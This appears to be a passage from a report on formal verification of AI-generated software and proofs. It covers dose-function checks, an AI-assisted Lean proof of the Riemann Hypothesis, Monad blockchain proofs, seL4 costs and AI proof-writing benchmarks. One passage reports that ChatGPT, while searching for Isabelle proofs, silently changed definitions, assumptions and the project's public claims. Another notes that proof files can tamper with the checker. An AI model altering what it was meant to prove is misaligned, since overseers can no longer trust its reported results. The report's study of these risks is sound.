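1. Write the theorem statement in a separate file before opening the vendor's proof. The hospital should write the definition of a correct dose itself, then test it on worked examples and trivial programs as it would any other specification.
2. Build the proof only in a sandbox, with no network access and nothing valuable inside. Building a Lean file can run any code its author put there. If that code alters Lean itself, no later check on the same machine means anything.
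3. List the axioms and reject the proof if it uses any beyond the three standard ones. This rules out unfinished steps, the vendor's own assumptions and calculations that rely on the compiler.
4. Run comparator with both the official kernel and nanoda, using the latest version of each. If either rejects the proof, someone has to find out why before the hospital accepts it. For a function that sets drug doses, a third checker on a different computer is worth the small extra effort.
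5. Confirm that the function in the theorem is the one that will run, and trace everything that passes data to it or uses its result. The hospital should test the compiled program on the pump itself and fuzz any code that reads files or messages.
6. Keep the proof and a record of the versions that checked it, and check it again whenever a release fixes a soundness bug. A hospital that accepted a proof on 20 July 2026 would have had to repeat the check four times by 21 August.

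## Which fields each tool can cover

All four kinds of tool can check the dose function, because its requirement is arithmetic. A hospital might also ask an AI system for a staff rota, a discharge letter or the control software for a pump. How much of each a tool can check depends on whether someone can state the requirement exactly, and whether that statement refers only to things the tool can represent.

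A solver can check "the largest multiple of 5 mg that is not above m" because the requirement is exact and refers only to values the solver is given. "The dose is right for the patient's true weight" is just as exact, but a solver can't check it because it has only the number w and no access to the patient. No tool can check "the dose is sensible" until someone defines "sensible" exactly. Tests can cover some claims about the physical world, since a tester can put a real weight on a real scale, but they still need an exact expected result.

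The table gives the most that each tool can usually contribute in ten fields, leaving cost aside.

| Field | Unit tests | Constraint checks | Automatic verifiers | Proof assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Single cases | Searches for counterexamples | Some arithmetic and logic | Any theorem someone can state formally |
| Parsers, compression, cryptography | Known files and published test values | Sizes, formats, round trips | Whole functions | Whole algorithms |
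| Operating-system and network code | Behaviour on real equipment | Message formats, limits | Selected functions | Selected functions and protocols |
| Blockchain contracts | Known transactions | Balances after each transaction | Contract rules for every transaction | Contracts and the chain's own design |
| Hardware | Finished chips | Rules on simulated signals | Most of a chip's logic | Difficult arithmetic circuits |
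| Access rules and configurations | Chosen requests | Every request, with a solver | The program that applies the rules | The meaning of the rule language |
| Plans and schedules | The planning program on small cases | Every stated rule | The program that checks plans | Claims that no better plan exists |
| Ordinary business applications | Most behaviour | Totals, formats, permissions | Small critical functions | The same functions, if outsiders need evidence |
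| Control of physical machines | Trials of the real machine | Limits on commands and readings | Control code, given a model of the machine | Control theory, given the same model |
| Medical, legal and factual prose | Programs that compute its figures | Figures, quotations, formal rules | Calculations behind the figures | Mathematical arguments in the text |

### Mathematics: the Riemann Hypothesis

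Mathematics is the best fit for a proof assistant because its objects are completely determined by their definitions. For example, the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, can be stated without any measurement or model of the world. Under the hypothesis, the zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

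On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. A day later, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which formalises mathematics in Lean, certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge also claimed the generalised hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of related functions, but the certificate covers only the original.

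The formal statement was unusually trustworthy because other people had written it first. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, more than a year before the proof existed. By contrast, González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a project on a Lean forum and claimed that it formalised a condition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, with no unfinished steps. Five minutes later, a reader quoted a line from the file with a comment describing the zeta function as a stub, a stand-in for the real definition.

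Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches the checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement. Buzzard wanted to know if the Lean statement says the same thing as the conjecture in ordinary mathematics, if the files compile, if they really prove that statement, and if the proof takes advantage of a kernel bug. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published his own answers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He reported that all 175,187 files compiled, the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. He ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose proof he was checking, but he published the scripts so that others could repeat them. According to ENTER.CO's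 *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

After the summer's kernel faults, agreement between ordinary checkers might not have satisfied everyone. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to the joint statement that Mint quotes. ENTER.CO reports the same guarantee for nanoda, which is hard to reconcile with the false proof that nanoda accepted earlier in the year. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all of them accepted it. The new version is a rewrite of the original proof, not a second discovery of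 the result, but it is far easier to store, recheck and study.

### What remains in dispute about the Riemann proof

By about 1 December, critics had raised points of terminology and technique, but nobody had documented a fundamental error, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Since the announcement, people have mostly argued about whether anyone understands the proof and whether it was right to release it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to a press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Anthropic had listed on the stock market that week, so it had a commercial interest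 in the publicity. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Written explanations are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions in classical language and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but does not derive one arithmetic bound. Neither gap casts doubt on the Lean proof, but a reader who relies on a written version is relying on an argument that Lean's kernel has not checked.

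A written proof and its Lean counterpart can differ badly. OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations with both a written proof and a Lean proof. In a paper Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so its acceptance may be no evidence for the written argument. This problem didn't arise with the Riemann proof because it had no written version.

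A human proof of the same hypothesis shows how mathematicians check a proof without a kernel. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, once Masullo's thesis adviser, had been reading it for months and considered it credible, without major gaps. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo had said that the draft wasn't ready for release. Specialists will have to read the draft to determine whether those problems are fatal.

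Extensions of the Riemann proof must be checked separately. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced a version for a wider class of zeta functions. According to Root.cz, an outside check confirmed that this version compiles and relies on three extra axioms, which Axiom had declared. The axioms stand in for published theorems, and someone still has to confirm that each matches the theorem it replaces.

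### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project

On 9 September 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Anthropic had fully formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean the week before and that this "hardly caused a stir". The theorem had been proved in the 1990s, so the formalisation added assurance rather than a new result.

The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, Axiom Math says its AI agents turned about 7,654 pages of it into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. The claim comes from the company itself, which has raised $200 million to build this kind of system.

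For the Riemann Hypothesis, a reader has to compare one short statement with its informal meaning. A reference work contains thousands of statements, and its definitions build on one another. If an early definition is slightly wrong, every later theorem that uses it may be about the wrong object, and the kernel will still accept them. The library's value to other mathematicians therefore depends on how carefully people compare it with the original text, which takes much longer than running the kernel.

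### Parsers, cryptography and operating-system code

Programs that transform data often have exact requirements, such as the round trip in lean-zip's theorem. In cryptography, a published standard defines the output for every input, so a proof can compare the code with the standard. According to Lean FRO, Microsoft Research reported in July 2026 that it had used Lean to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, a cryptographic library in production use. Such a proof doesn't show that nobody can break the cipher, because the cipher's security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, which cryptographers generally assume without proof.

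Parsers, which read files and messages, are harder to specify completely, but everyone accepts one requirement for them, that no input should make the program write outside its memory. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes work on a Linux kernel parser that reads descriptions of video devices. Two serious memory bugs were found in the same function sixteen years apart, and attackers had used the second as part of a method for unlocking phones. Klaus works for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of service.

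Her team copied the parser out of the kernel, used language models to help rewrite it in Rust, and ran both versions on the same generated inputs. After the team fixed one porting mistake, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 runs. A separate mismatch came from compiling the C code without a setting the kernel uses. While investigating it, the team realised that the number both versions produced was wrong.

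The parser computes the size of a video frame in bytes as bits per pixel × width × height, divided by 8, using 32-bit arithmetic. With 32 bits per pixel, a width of 16,384 and a height of 8,192, the product is 2^32, which wraps round to 0, so the parser records a frame size of 0 bytes instead of 536,870,912. A malformed device description can therefore stop the video driver from working, and some kernels would treat the resulting warning as fatal. The team found no way to use the error to corrupt memory.

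The proof had no part in this discovery. A proof that the Rust version matches the C version could not have revealed the bug, because both versions had it. Someone else had reported the bug ten days earlier, but the team's review found that the size could still be zero in a case the first patch had missed.

The team proved a narrower set of properties. They showed that the Rust version never has undefined behaviour (behaviour for which the language sets no rules), though Klaus points out that much of this follows from using safe Rust. The parser goes through its input twice, first to count items and reserve memory, then to write the items. The team proved that the count is never too low; a wrong count had caused the 2024 bug. The proof of the larger theorem, that the parser never stops abruptly on valid input, still lacked four lemmas. An AI prover helped by disproving the team's first version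 of the counting lemma, which had looked obviously true but failed when a running total overflowed.

The correct behaviour of a firewall is easier to specify than that of a parser. Suppose a hospital uses nftables, the packet filter in Linux, to keep its guest wifi away from the infusion pumps. The requirement "No packet from the guest network reaches a pump" is exact, and addresses and ports are numbers, so a solver can search for a guest packet that the rules would let through to a pump. The check covers only the rules. Its result holds for the real network only if the kernel code behind nftables applies them correctly, which is again a question about C code, and every pump is plugged into the right socket.

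### Blockchains: what the Monad proofs found

Proofs suit blockchain contracts because a contract is usually a short program that moves money according to fixed rules, and nobody can reverse a payment made by mistake. In the attack on a fund called the DAO, hostile code called the fund's withdrawal function again before the first call had finished, collecting the same money several times. The rule it broke, that nobody withdraws more than their share, is exact and refers to numbers the contract itself stores.

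The software that runs the blockchain is more complicated. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has published an account of verifying parts of Monad in Rocq. To save time, Monad accepts transactions before it has carried out the latest ones, so it relies on account balances that are a few blocks old, and a customer may have spent the money since then. Monad therefore reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions. The main theorem is that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs, because the whole chain would stop if one couldn't.

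The first design checked only the sender's balance. But a transaction from Bob could trigger code that emptied Alice's account, and a transaction that Monad had already accepted from Alice would then be unable to pay. The company found this while modelling the design in Rocq, before anyone had written the program. In June 2026 it gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8, at a high effort setting, and the model missed the fault. These are the four main cases:

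| Fault | How the company found it | Claude Opus 4.8, reviewing without a formal specification |
|---|---|---|
| Design checked only the sender's balance | Proof about the design | Missed it |
| Design mishandled the delay after a user raised the reserve | Proof about the design | Found it |
| Code read a balance without recording that it had relied on it | A test machine crashed | Missed it in repeated trials |
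| Code used a pointer to one array to read the next | Proof about the C++ code | Missed it, despite a hint about the kind of fault |

A finished proof did not catch the third fault because the proof covered a model of the design, and the code had departed from that model. Category Labs believes that a proof about the code would have caught it. When the company gave Claude a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, Claude produced a wrong one, but it found the fault when asked for a counterexample. The company now writes the specification first, asks Claude for a counterexample, and attempts a proof only if Claude finds none, because agents can spend days trying to prove something false.

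These trials are weak evidence about AI review in general, because they involve only four faults, which the company chose after the fact. The company acknowledges that the sample is too small for firm conclusions, but it was also recruiting verification engineers, so it had a reason to present proofs favourably. Claude found other real bugs in the same trials, including a subtle one in the design document and one in a function that nobody had proved correct, so review and proof seem to have caught different things.

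The proofs assume, without proving, seven properties of the part of Monad that runs contracts, and the Rust check that accepts transactions had no proof. The theorem about fees also did not rule out Monad cancelling transactions unnecessarily, which an internal review later found it was doing.

### Hardware, access rules and plans

A chip's logical design is a finite arrangement of gates and memory cells, so a tool can represent all of it. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, but a solver can compare the circuit with the definition of addition without trying each pair. Multiplication circuits are much harder for solvers and may need a proof assistant. None of these methods detects manufacturing flaws, so every finished chip still needs physical tests.

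Access rules are nearly as good a fit, especially in languages that allow automatic analysis, such as AWS's Cedar. The rule "Nobody outside the pharmacy can delete a dose record" refers only to users, groups and actions, all of which the system stores. But the system doesn't store who needs which record, so to enforce "Only staff who need a record can read it", the hospital has to replace need with something on file, such as being on shift on the patient's ward. It then has to accept that a consultant called in from another ward will sometimes have no access.

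Plans are hard to verify because the numbers in them may be wrong. A validator can confirm that a delivery plan reaches every ward by 9 o'clock if each trip takes the stated time, but it can't detect that the lift is slow on Mondays. A team can allow for such delays by requiring the plan to work even if every trip takes 30% longer. The validator can check this requirement, but it will reject some plans that would have worked.

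### Ordinary business applications

Most commercial software has some exact requirements among many vague ones. For example, an invoice total should equal the sum of its lines plus tax, and a customer should never see another customer's orders. An automatic verifier can handle both of these requirements. But nobody can write a postcondition requiring a search page to show people what they were looking for. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the general point in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026): "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct."

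Several companies are betting that AI systems can verify much more of this software than people did. Axiom Math was valued at $1.6 billion in March 2026 and its rival Harmonic at $1.45 billion, both because of systems that had first succeeded at mathematics. Metz, writing in the New York Times after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, describes a similar start-up, &Truth, whose co-founder Clark Barrett wants to apply the methods behind the recent mathematical proofs to software. Metz reports that this is difficult because software is messier than mathematics and designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people start using a product.

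However, part of a vague requirement can be made exact enough to prove. "Easy to use" was too vague, but after finding that Monad cancelled some transactions for no good reason, Category Labs worked out an exact rule that would have prevented this: Monad should cancel a transaction only if letting it through could leave a later one unable to pay its fee. User complaints are probably the best source of such rules, so many of the rules will be found after the software is already running.

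### Proofs about machines in the physical world

An infusion pump with correct software can still deliver the wrong amount of a drug if its tube is kinked or a part has worn down. Proving anything about the drug that reaches the patient requires a mathematical model of the pump. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that proofs can be based on explicit models of this kind and proposes extending the approach to powerful AI systems acting in the world. Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that such models can't be made accurate enough.

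A simple inequality helps to locate the disagreement:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while the model holds) + P(the model fails)

A proof can reduce the first term to zero but doesn't affect the second, which has to be estimated from data. If the model of the pump fails in one treatment in 1,000, the proof can't support a guarantee stronger than one failure in 1,000. By the 3/n bound, showing that the model fails no more often than that takes about 3,000 treatments with no model failures.

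Defenders can answer that a model need not be accurate if it errs on the safe side. Suppose a pump's motor pushes out at most 0.11 ml per turn. If the software never allows more than 90 turns an hour, the patient can't receive more than 9.9 ml an hour. The exact volume per turn may vary with temperature and wear, but the proof needs only an upper limit that engineers can measure. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues likewise requires quantitative guarantees, so a model can include uncertainty instead of a single prediction.

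But the upper limit assumes that fluid moves only when the motor turns. If a valve breaks and gravity empties the bag, that assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. Engineers can add a flow sensor that closes a clamp when the reading leaves the expected range, so that such a failure stops the infusion rather than causing an overdose. This works well for a machine that is safe when it stops, but stopping a ventilator is dangerous, and stopping a car on a motorway may be too.

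The objection gets stronger as the requirement gets broader. "At most 9.9 ml an hour" involves a motor, a tube and a clamp, while "the drug does not harm the patient" involves her kidneys, her other medicines and conditions that nobody has diagnosed. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the model would have to include how those people respond, and nobody knows how to put a trustworthy upper limit on that. So the programme looks sound for machines with a few measurable quantities and a safe way to stop, but Dickson's side has a much stronger argument about open-ended harm.

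Two of the paper's authors have since supported work on software, where the problem of physical models largely disappears. Barrett has done so at &Truth, and Max Tegmark has promoted Signal Shot, a project that the Beneficial AI Foundation launched in April 2026. According to Lean FRO (2026), the project aims to find out whether anyone can prove that the cryptography in the Signal messenger's actual code is secure. Success would be valuable, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about the physical world.

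### Medical, legal and factual prose

Suppose an AI system writes this recommendation: "The patient weighs 40 kg and her kidney function is normal. None of her current medicines interacts with this drug. Give 395 mg. It is the best treatment for her infection, and the side effects are acceptable." No tool can accept or reject the paragraph as a whole. Software can split it into claims and check some of them, if the hospital has the right data:

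| Claim | What a tool can check | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs 40 kg | The number matches her record | Whether the record is right and recent |
| Her kidney function is normal | The last laboratory result lies in the normal range | Whether anything has changed since |
| None of her medicines interacts with the drug | No listed medicine appears in an interaction table | Medicines missing from the list or the table |
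| Give 395 mg | The dose follows from her weight, the rate and the cap | Whether that rate suits this patient |
| It is the best treatment | Whether the drug appears in a guideline for the diagnosis | The diagnosis, and whether she is an exception |
| The side effects are acceptable | Nothing | Asking her |

A proof can establish the fourth claim for every weight, rate and cap. It doesn't support the fifth claim, which matters more because a correctly calculated dose of the wrong antibiotic won't cure her. A reader who sees "verified" beside the paragraph could easily assume that both claims were proved. The hospital should attach each verdict to the claim it concerns and mark the other claims as unchecked.

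Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If the paragraph doesn't mention the patient's penicillin allergy, there is no false sentence to reject. A constraint check can help by starting from the patient's record instead of the text and holding back any recommendation that doesn't name every allergy on file. This only catches the kinds of omission that someone thought to check for.

Software can also check some parts of legal and factual writing but not others. It can calculate a filing deadline from a date and a rule, or confirm that a cited judgment exists and contains the quoted words. A court has to decide whether a delay was "reasonable", and two competent judges may disagree. In a news summary, a program can match each quotation to its source, but an accurate quotation can still mislead if the speaker retracted the statement in the next sentence.

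## What each tool costs

For a program as small as the dose function, every tool is affordable. A pharmacist can work out six expected doses in a few minutes, and Dafny should need no hints to prove the correct version. Costs diverge as programs grow, and published figures are hard to compare because some studies count tokens, which AI companies charge for, while others count expert hours or lines of proof. It helps to divide the cost into parts that apply to every tool:

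| Part of the cost | Example for the dose function |
|---|---|
| Stating the requirement | Agreeing that rounding comes after the cap |
| Producing the tests or proof | Writing six tests, or a loop invariant |
| Computing time | The solver's search for a counterexample |
| Expert review | A pharmacist reading the table of implied doses |
| Delay | The ward waiting for a new version |
| False rejections | A programmer investigating correct code after a time-out |
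| Upkeep | Repairing the proof after a solver update |

False rejections can cost more than running the verifier. In the earlier example of 1,000 server configurations, the verifier rejected 40 of the 800 correct ones. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) puts the average pay of US test engineers at $52 an hour. If an engineer spends an hour checking each of the 40, the rejections cost $2,080. If the verifier rejected 85% of correct configurations, as the AWS service did with correct answers about policies, the rejections would cost about $35,000.

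### Proof by hand: seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. It has about 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 of those lines and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code.

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort:

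| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the code meets the specifications | 11 |

The work took 22.7 person-years in total, or $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would take eight person-years, or $127 a line, because it could reuse the tools and experience. They considered even $362 cheap, because the industry's rule of thumb for a lower level of security certification was $1,000 a line. (Their 2009 paper gave $10,000, which they later called a typo.) During the proof, they also found 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16.

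*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that CompCert, the verified C compiler, had taken 50,000 lines of Rocq and four person-years by 2011. Those lines include the compiler itself, so they don't give a ratio of proof to code. Some projects need much less proof per line of code than seL4. A Haskell library of data structures took 8.9 lines, according to work cited in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025).

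### Proof with AI assistance

CertiCoq, a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq, offers one close comparison of human and AI proof effort. Human experts spent several months proving one of its steps correct. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proved a closely related step in roughly 96 hours, producing about 7,800 lines. People guided the model and reviewed its work but wrote none of the proof. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it could use the human proof as a template and the theorem it proved covers only programs that finish running.

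De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* reports a similar case from mathematics, in which one mathematician working with an AI agent formalised the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. The previous formalisation had taken dozens of contributors more than a year.

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, measured the cost in dollars. They took 849 proof tasks from eight systems verified with Verus, including an operating system and a memory allocator, removed the proofs and had models write new ones. Each task covered one function or lemma. These are some of the results:

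| Model and task | Tasks proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a specialised agent | 56% | $0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a general coding agent | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with a general coding agent | 94% | $13.65 |
| Opus 4.5, without the experts' helper lemmas | 87% | $52 |
| The same, on the hardest project | 41% | $96 |

Opus 4.5 took about 15 minutes per task with the helper lemmas and 31 minutes without them, so the delay was small either way. The lemmas affected cost more than time, because experts had used them to break long proofs into manageable steps. One failed attempt cost more than $500.

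A team could try the cheap model first and pay for the expensive one only when the cheap one fails. This would cost about $6.50 per task at the average prices, though the remaining tasks would be harder and would probably cost more. Specialised training can also reduce costs. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a small model trained to write Verus proofs solved 49% of its tasks at $0.61 each when it could repair its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without repairs, solved 46% at $8.04 each.

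Simpler claims can be much cheaper to verify. *VERITAS* (2026) reports a cost of less than one cent per theorem on a 244-theorem Lean benchmark. The 2025 study of backend systems spent an average of $2.19 on each function that other programs could call, about what a test engineer earns in two and a half minutes, but it proved only a little over half of its theorems. For constraint checks, *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) reports that a model used about 100,000 tokens to write and repair the solver rules for one piece of blockchain software.

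Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, estimate the cost of generating a whole program and its proofs. In their language, people write only specifications, each of which must allow exactly one answer per input, and an AI system writes the Dafny code and proofs. GPT-6 Astra took several days and 1.4 billion tokens to turn a 4,088-line specification of the language's own translator into 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. They estimate that the tokens would have cost $1,950 at standard prices, or about 41 cents per line of code.

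That is about 300 times less than the $127 a line estimated for a second seL4, but the seL4 estimate covers all the work, including writing the kernel. The Djinnlang figure excludes the human labor of writing and correcting a specification almost as long as the code.

Cheap proofs can also come with slow programs. On three smaller specifications, Astra's work cost $47 and Claude Fable 5.1's cost $1,026, including $666 spent on making the programs faster. Both models completed all the required proofs, but on hard sudoku puzzles Astra's optimised solver took 48 seconds and Fable's took 0.13 seconds. Both solvers passed because the specifications set no limit on running time.

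### Repairing proofs when code or tools change

Even a small change to verified code can require a lot of new proof. Klein and colleagues report that small optimisations to the seL4 kernel took a day to write and two or three days to verify. Changing how the kernel handled replies between programs affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, because it broke conditions that many other proofs relied on. In return, the team no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code, whereas bug fixing takes up much of the maintenance of ordinary software.

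A proof can also stop working even when nobody has changed the code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes SPARK code for copying memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The newest prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete some of them. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and kept postponing it. After he discussed the strategy with an AI agent and gave it a few hints, the agent finished the repair in about an hour. He then had it simplify the proof so that the prover's time limit could be cut from 600 seconds to 120.

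Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, and this is a single success that he chose to publish. The task also suited an agent unusually well, because the code already contained its specification and many notes for the prover on why it was correct, and Ochem knew that the code had no fault. He could not assume that if a proof failed after someone edited the code, because the edit may have introduced a bug.

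Many proof repairs are tiny. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) examined proofs that broke after routine restructuring of a program. A fixed edit that added one name to the proof repaired 109 of the 139 failures to which it applied. A script can make such edits at almost no cost. Having an agent write a new proof after every change to the program would cost $13.65 each time at the average price for Opus 4.5, or $273 for a function that changes 20 times. Yang and colleagues doubt that many developers would pay this.

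Someone also has to check what the agent changed. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project that began with nine files of definitions and theorem statements. ChatGPT helped search for the proofs, and the developers accepted its edits one by one. When they later compared the files with the original outline, they found that definitions, assumptions and even the project's public claims had changed. Freezing everything except the proof makes this review much less work, unless a definition needs to change.

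*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) reports a repair of this harder kind. A new feature in a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that other programs no longer use, had invalidated the central condition in the collector's old proof. The paper describes the agent's work as supervised maintenance and stresses that the final theorem had to be stated correctly as well as proved.

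### Computing time for repeated checks

Mutation testing takes roughly the running time of the test suite multiplied by the number of mutants. A 30-second suite with 1,000 mutants takes more than eight hours on one processor, although stopping at the first failed test shortens this. A property-based test runs the program once per generated input, so 10,000 inputs at a millisecond each take ten seconds. The team can choose the number of inputs or mutants to fit the time available, and may allow much more time for important software. The researchers who tested CompCert with random programs used about six CPU-years, according to a passage quoted in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*.

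Solver calls are less predictable, because a small change in a formula can turn a one-second search into one that never finishes. Teams therefore set time limits. Djinnlang allows 120 seconds for each of the translator's 2,106 proof obligations, so a full run on one processor could take up to about 70 hours, though most obligations should finish far sooner. The prover took up most of the time in Ochem's repair, but he thinks running it was much cheaper than running a large language model for as long.

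Rechecking a finished proof in a proof assistant doesn't require an AI system to search for the proof again. The seL4 team rechecks its proofs automatically after every change to the code, much as other teams rerun their tests. Even a short proof can take a long time to recheck, because one short command can start a long calculation. *Lean Refactor* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the length of Lean proofs and their compilation time.

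### Published figures for each tool

The next table lists these figures alongside some from earlier sections. A dash means the studies cited for that tool give no usable figure.

| Tool | Producing the tests, rules or proof | Expert review | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Over 15% of development time, by hand | — | — |
| Property-based tests | $5.56 per bug report, with an agent | About an hour per bug | — |
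| Constraint checks | About 100,000 tokens per piece of code | Several hours for one refund policy | — |
| Automatic verifiers | $13.65 per function or lemma, with Opus 4.5 | — | About an hour of agent time for one repair |
| Proof assistants, by hand | $362 per line of code, including writing it | Part of the $362 | Two to three days per one-day optimisation |
| Proof assistants, with AI | Under 1 cent per benchmark theorem; about 96 hours for one compiler step | — | — |

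The rows can't be ranked because they use different units. The most serious gap is that none of these studies measured how long experts take to review AI-written proofs and their specifications.

### Will proof become cheap enough for ordinary software?

In *Prediction*, published in December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software development (Kleppmann, 2025). He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Proofs are expensive because they take so long to write and because, he guesses, only a few hundred people can write them. If AI systems write the proofs instead, many more programs become worth verifying. Mistakes in these proofs do little harm, because the proof checker rejects invalid ones. AI-written code also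 increases demand for verification, since a proof could replace human review.

Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty will move to the specification, but he thinks writing one is much easier than writing a proof. The seL4 figures seem to support him. The main specification took four person-months, less than 2% of the effort spent on verification. But the first stage of the proof then led to about 300 changes in it and another 200 in a more detailed specification. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the design or its algorithms. An AI system might find such problems faster, but someone who knows what the kernel is for still has to decide how to resolve many of them. On a smaller scale, failed proofs in the Djinnlang project exposed four bugs in its draft specification.

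The work people still have to do limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a hospital spends 10 hours agreeing on and reviewing a specification and 90 hours on the proof. If AI cuts the proof to 0.9 hours, the total falls from 100 hours to 10.9, and any further saving has to come mostly from the 10 hours spent on the specification. An AI system can draft the specification and list its consequences, but it can't decide for the hospital whether a 1 kg patient should receive 0 mg.

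De Moura suggests reducing this work by using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification. The AI system then proves that a faster program always gives the same results. This helps when the code is complicated because it has to be fast. It would do little for the dose function, where the simple version is already fast enough and the hard part is agreeing on the rounding rule.

The evidence for cheaper proof-writing is strong for well-specified functions and for proofs that resemble existing ones, but weaker for whole systems. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models are good at dividing a project's overall goal into the right specification for each function. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that proof development for seL4 remains largely human-driven. Kleppmann also called it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof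 past a checker, which looks too confident after the kernel faults of 2026. Some companies go further, such as Galois, whose *AI + formal methods* advertises verification that is "dramatically faster, cheaper" but gives no figures.

Certification may prove slower to change than proof-writing. The CompCert compiler already had its main correctness theorem in 2011. According to its website, developers of critical avionics software could not claim certification credit for using it until March 2026, for a computer used in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, and the qualification was "a huge effort". De Moura, who leads Lean's development, however, expects verified code generation to cut certification from years to weeks in fields such as aerospace.

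## Choosing a combination of tools, with three worked cases

Each kind of tool misses faults that another would catch, so a team checking high-stakes output will usually need more than one. The best-documented case of combined use is Cedar, AWS's language for writing access policies. An application sends each request to Cedar's authorizer, which allows or denies it according to the policies. Cedar's validator checks the policies in advance for errors such as a misspelled attribute.

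### How Amazon verified Cedar

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The team wrote a readable 1,673-line model of both components in Lean and proved properties of it, including that Cedar denies a request whenever a policy forbids it, even if other policies allow it. Customers run a separate 15,693-line Rust program, because Lean lacks many useful libraries and few developers know it.

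No proof covers the Rust program. Instead, the team runs the program and the model on millions of random policies and requests and compares the answers, which is called differential testing. The parser has no Lean model, so the team checks it with property-based tests. By 2024, the methods had found these bugs:

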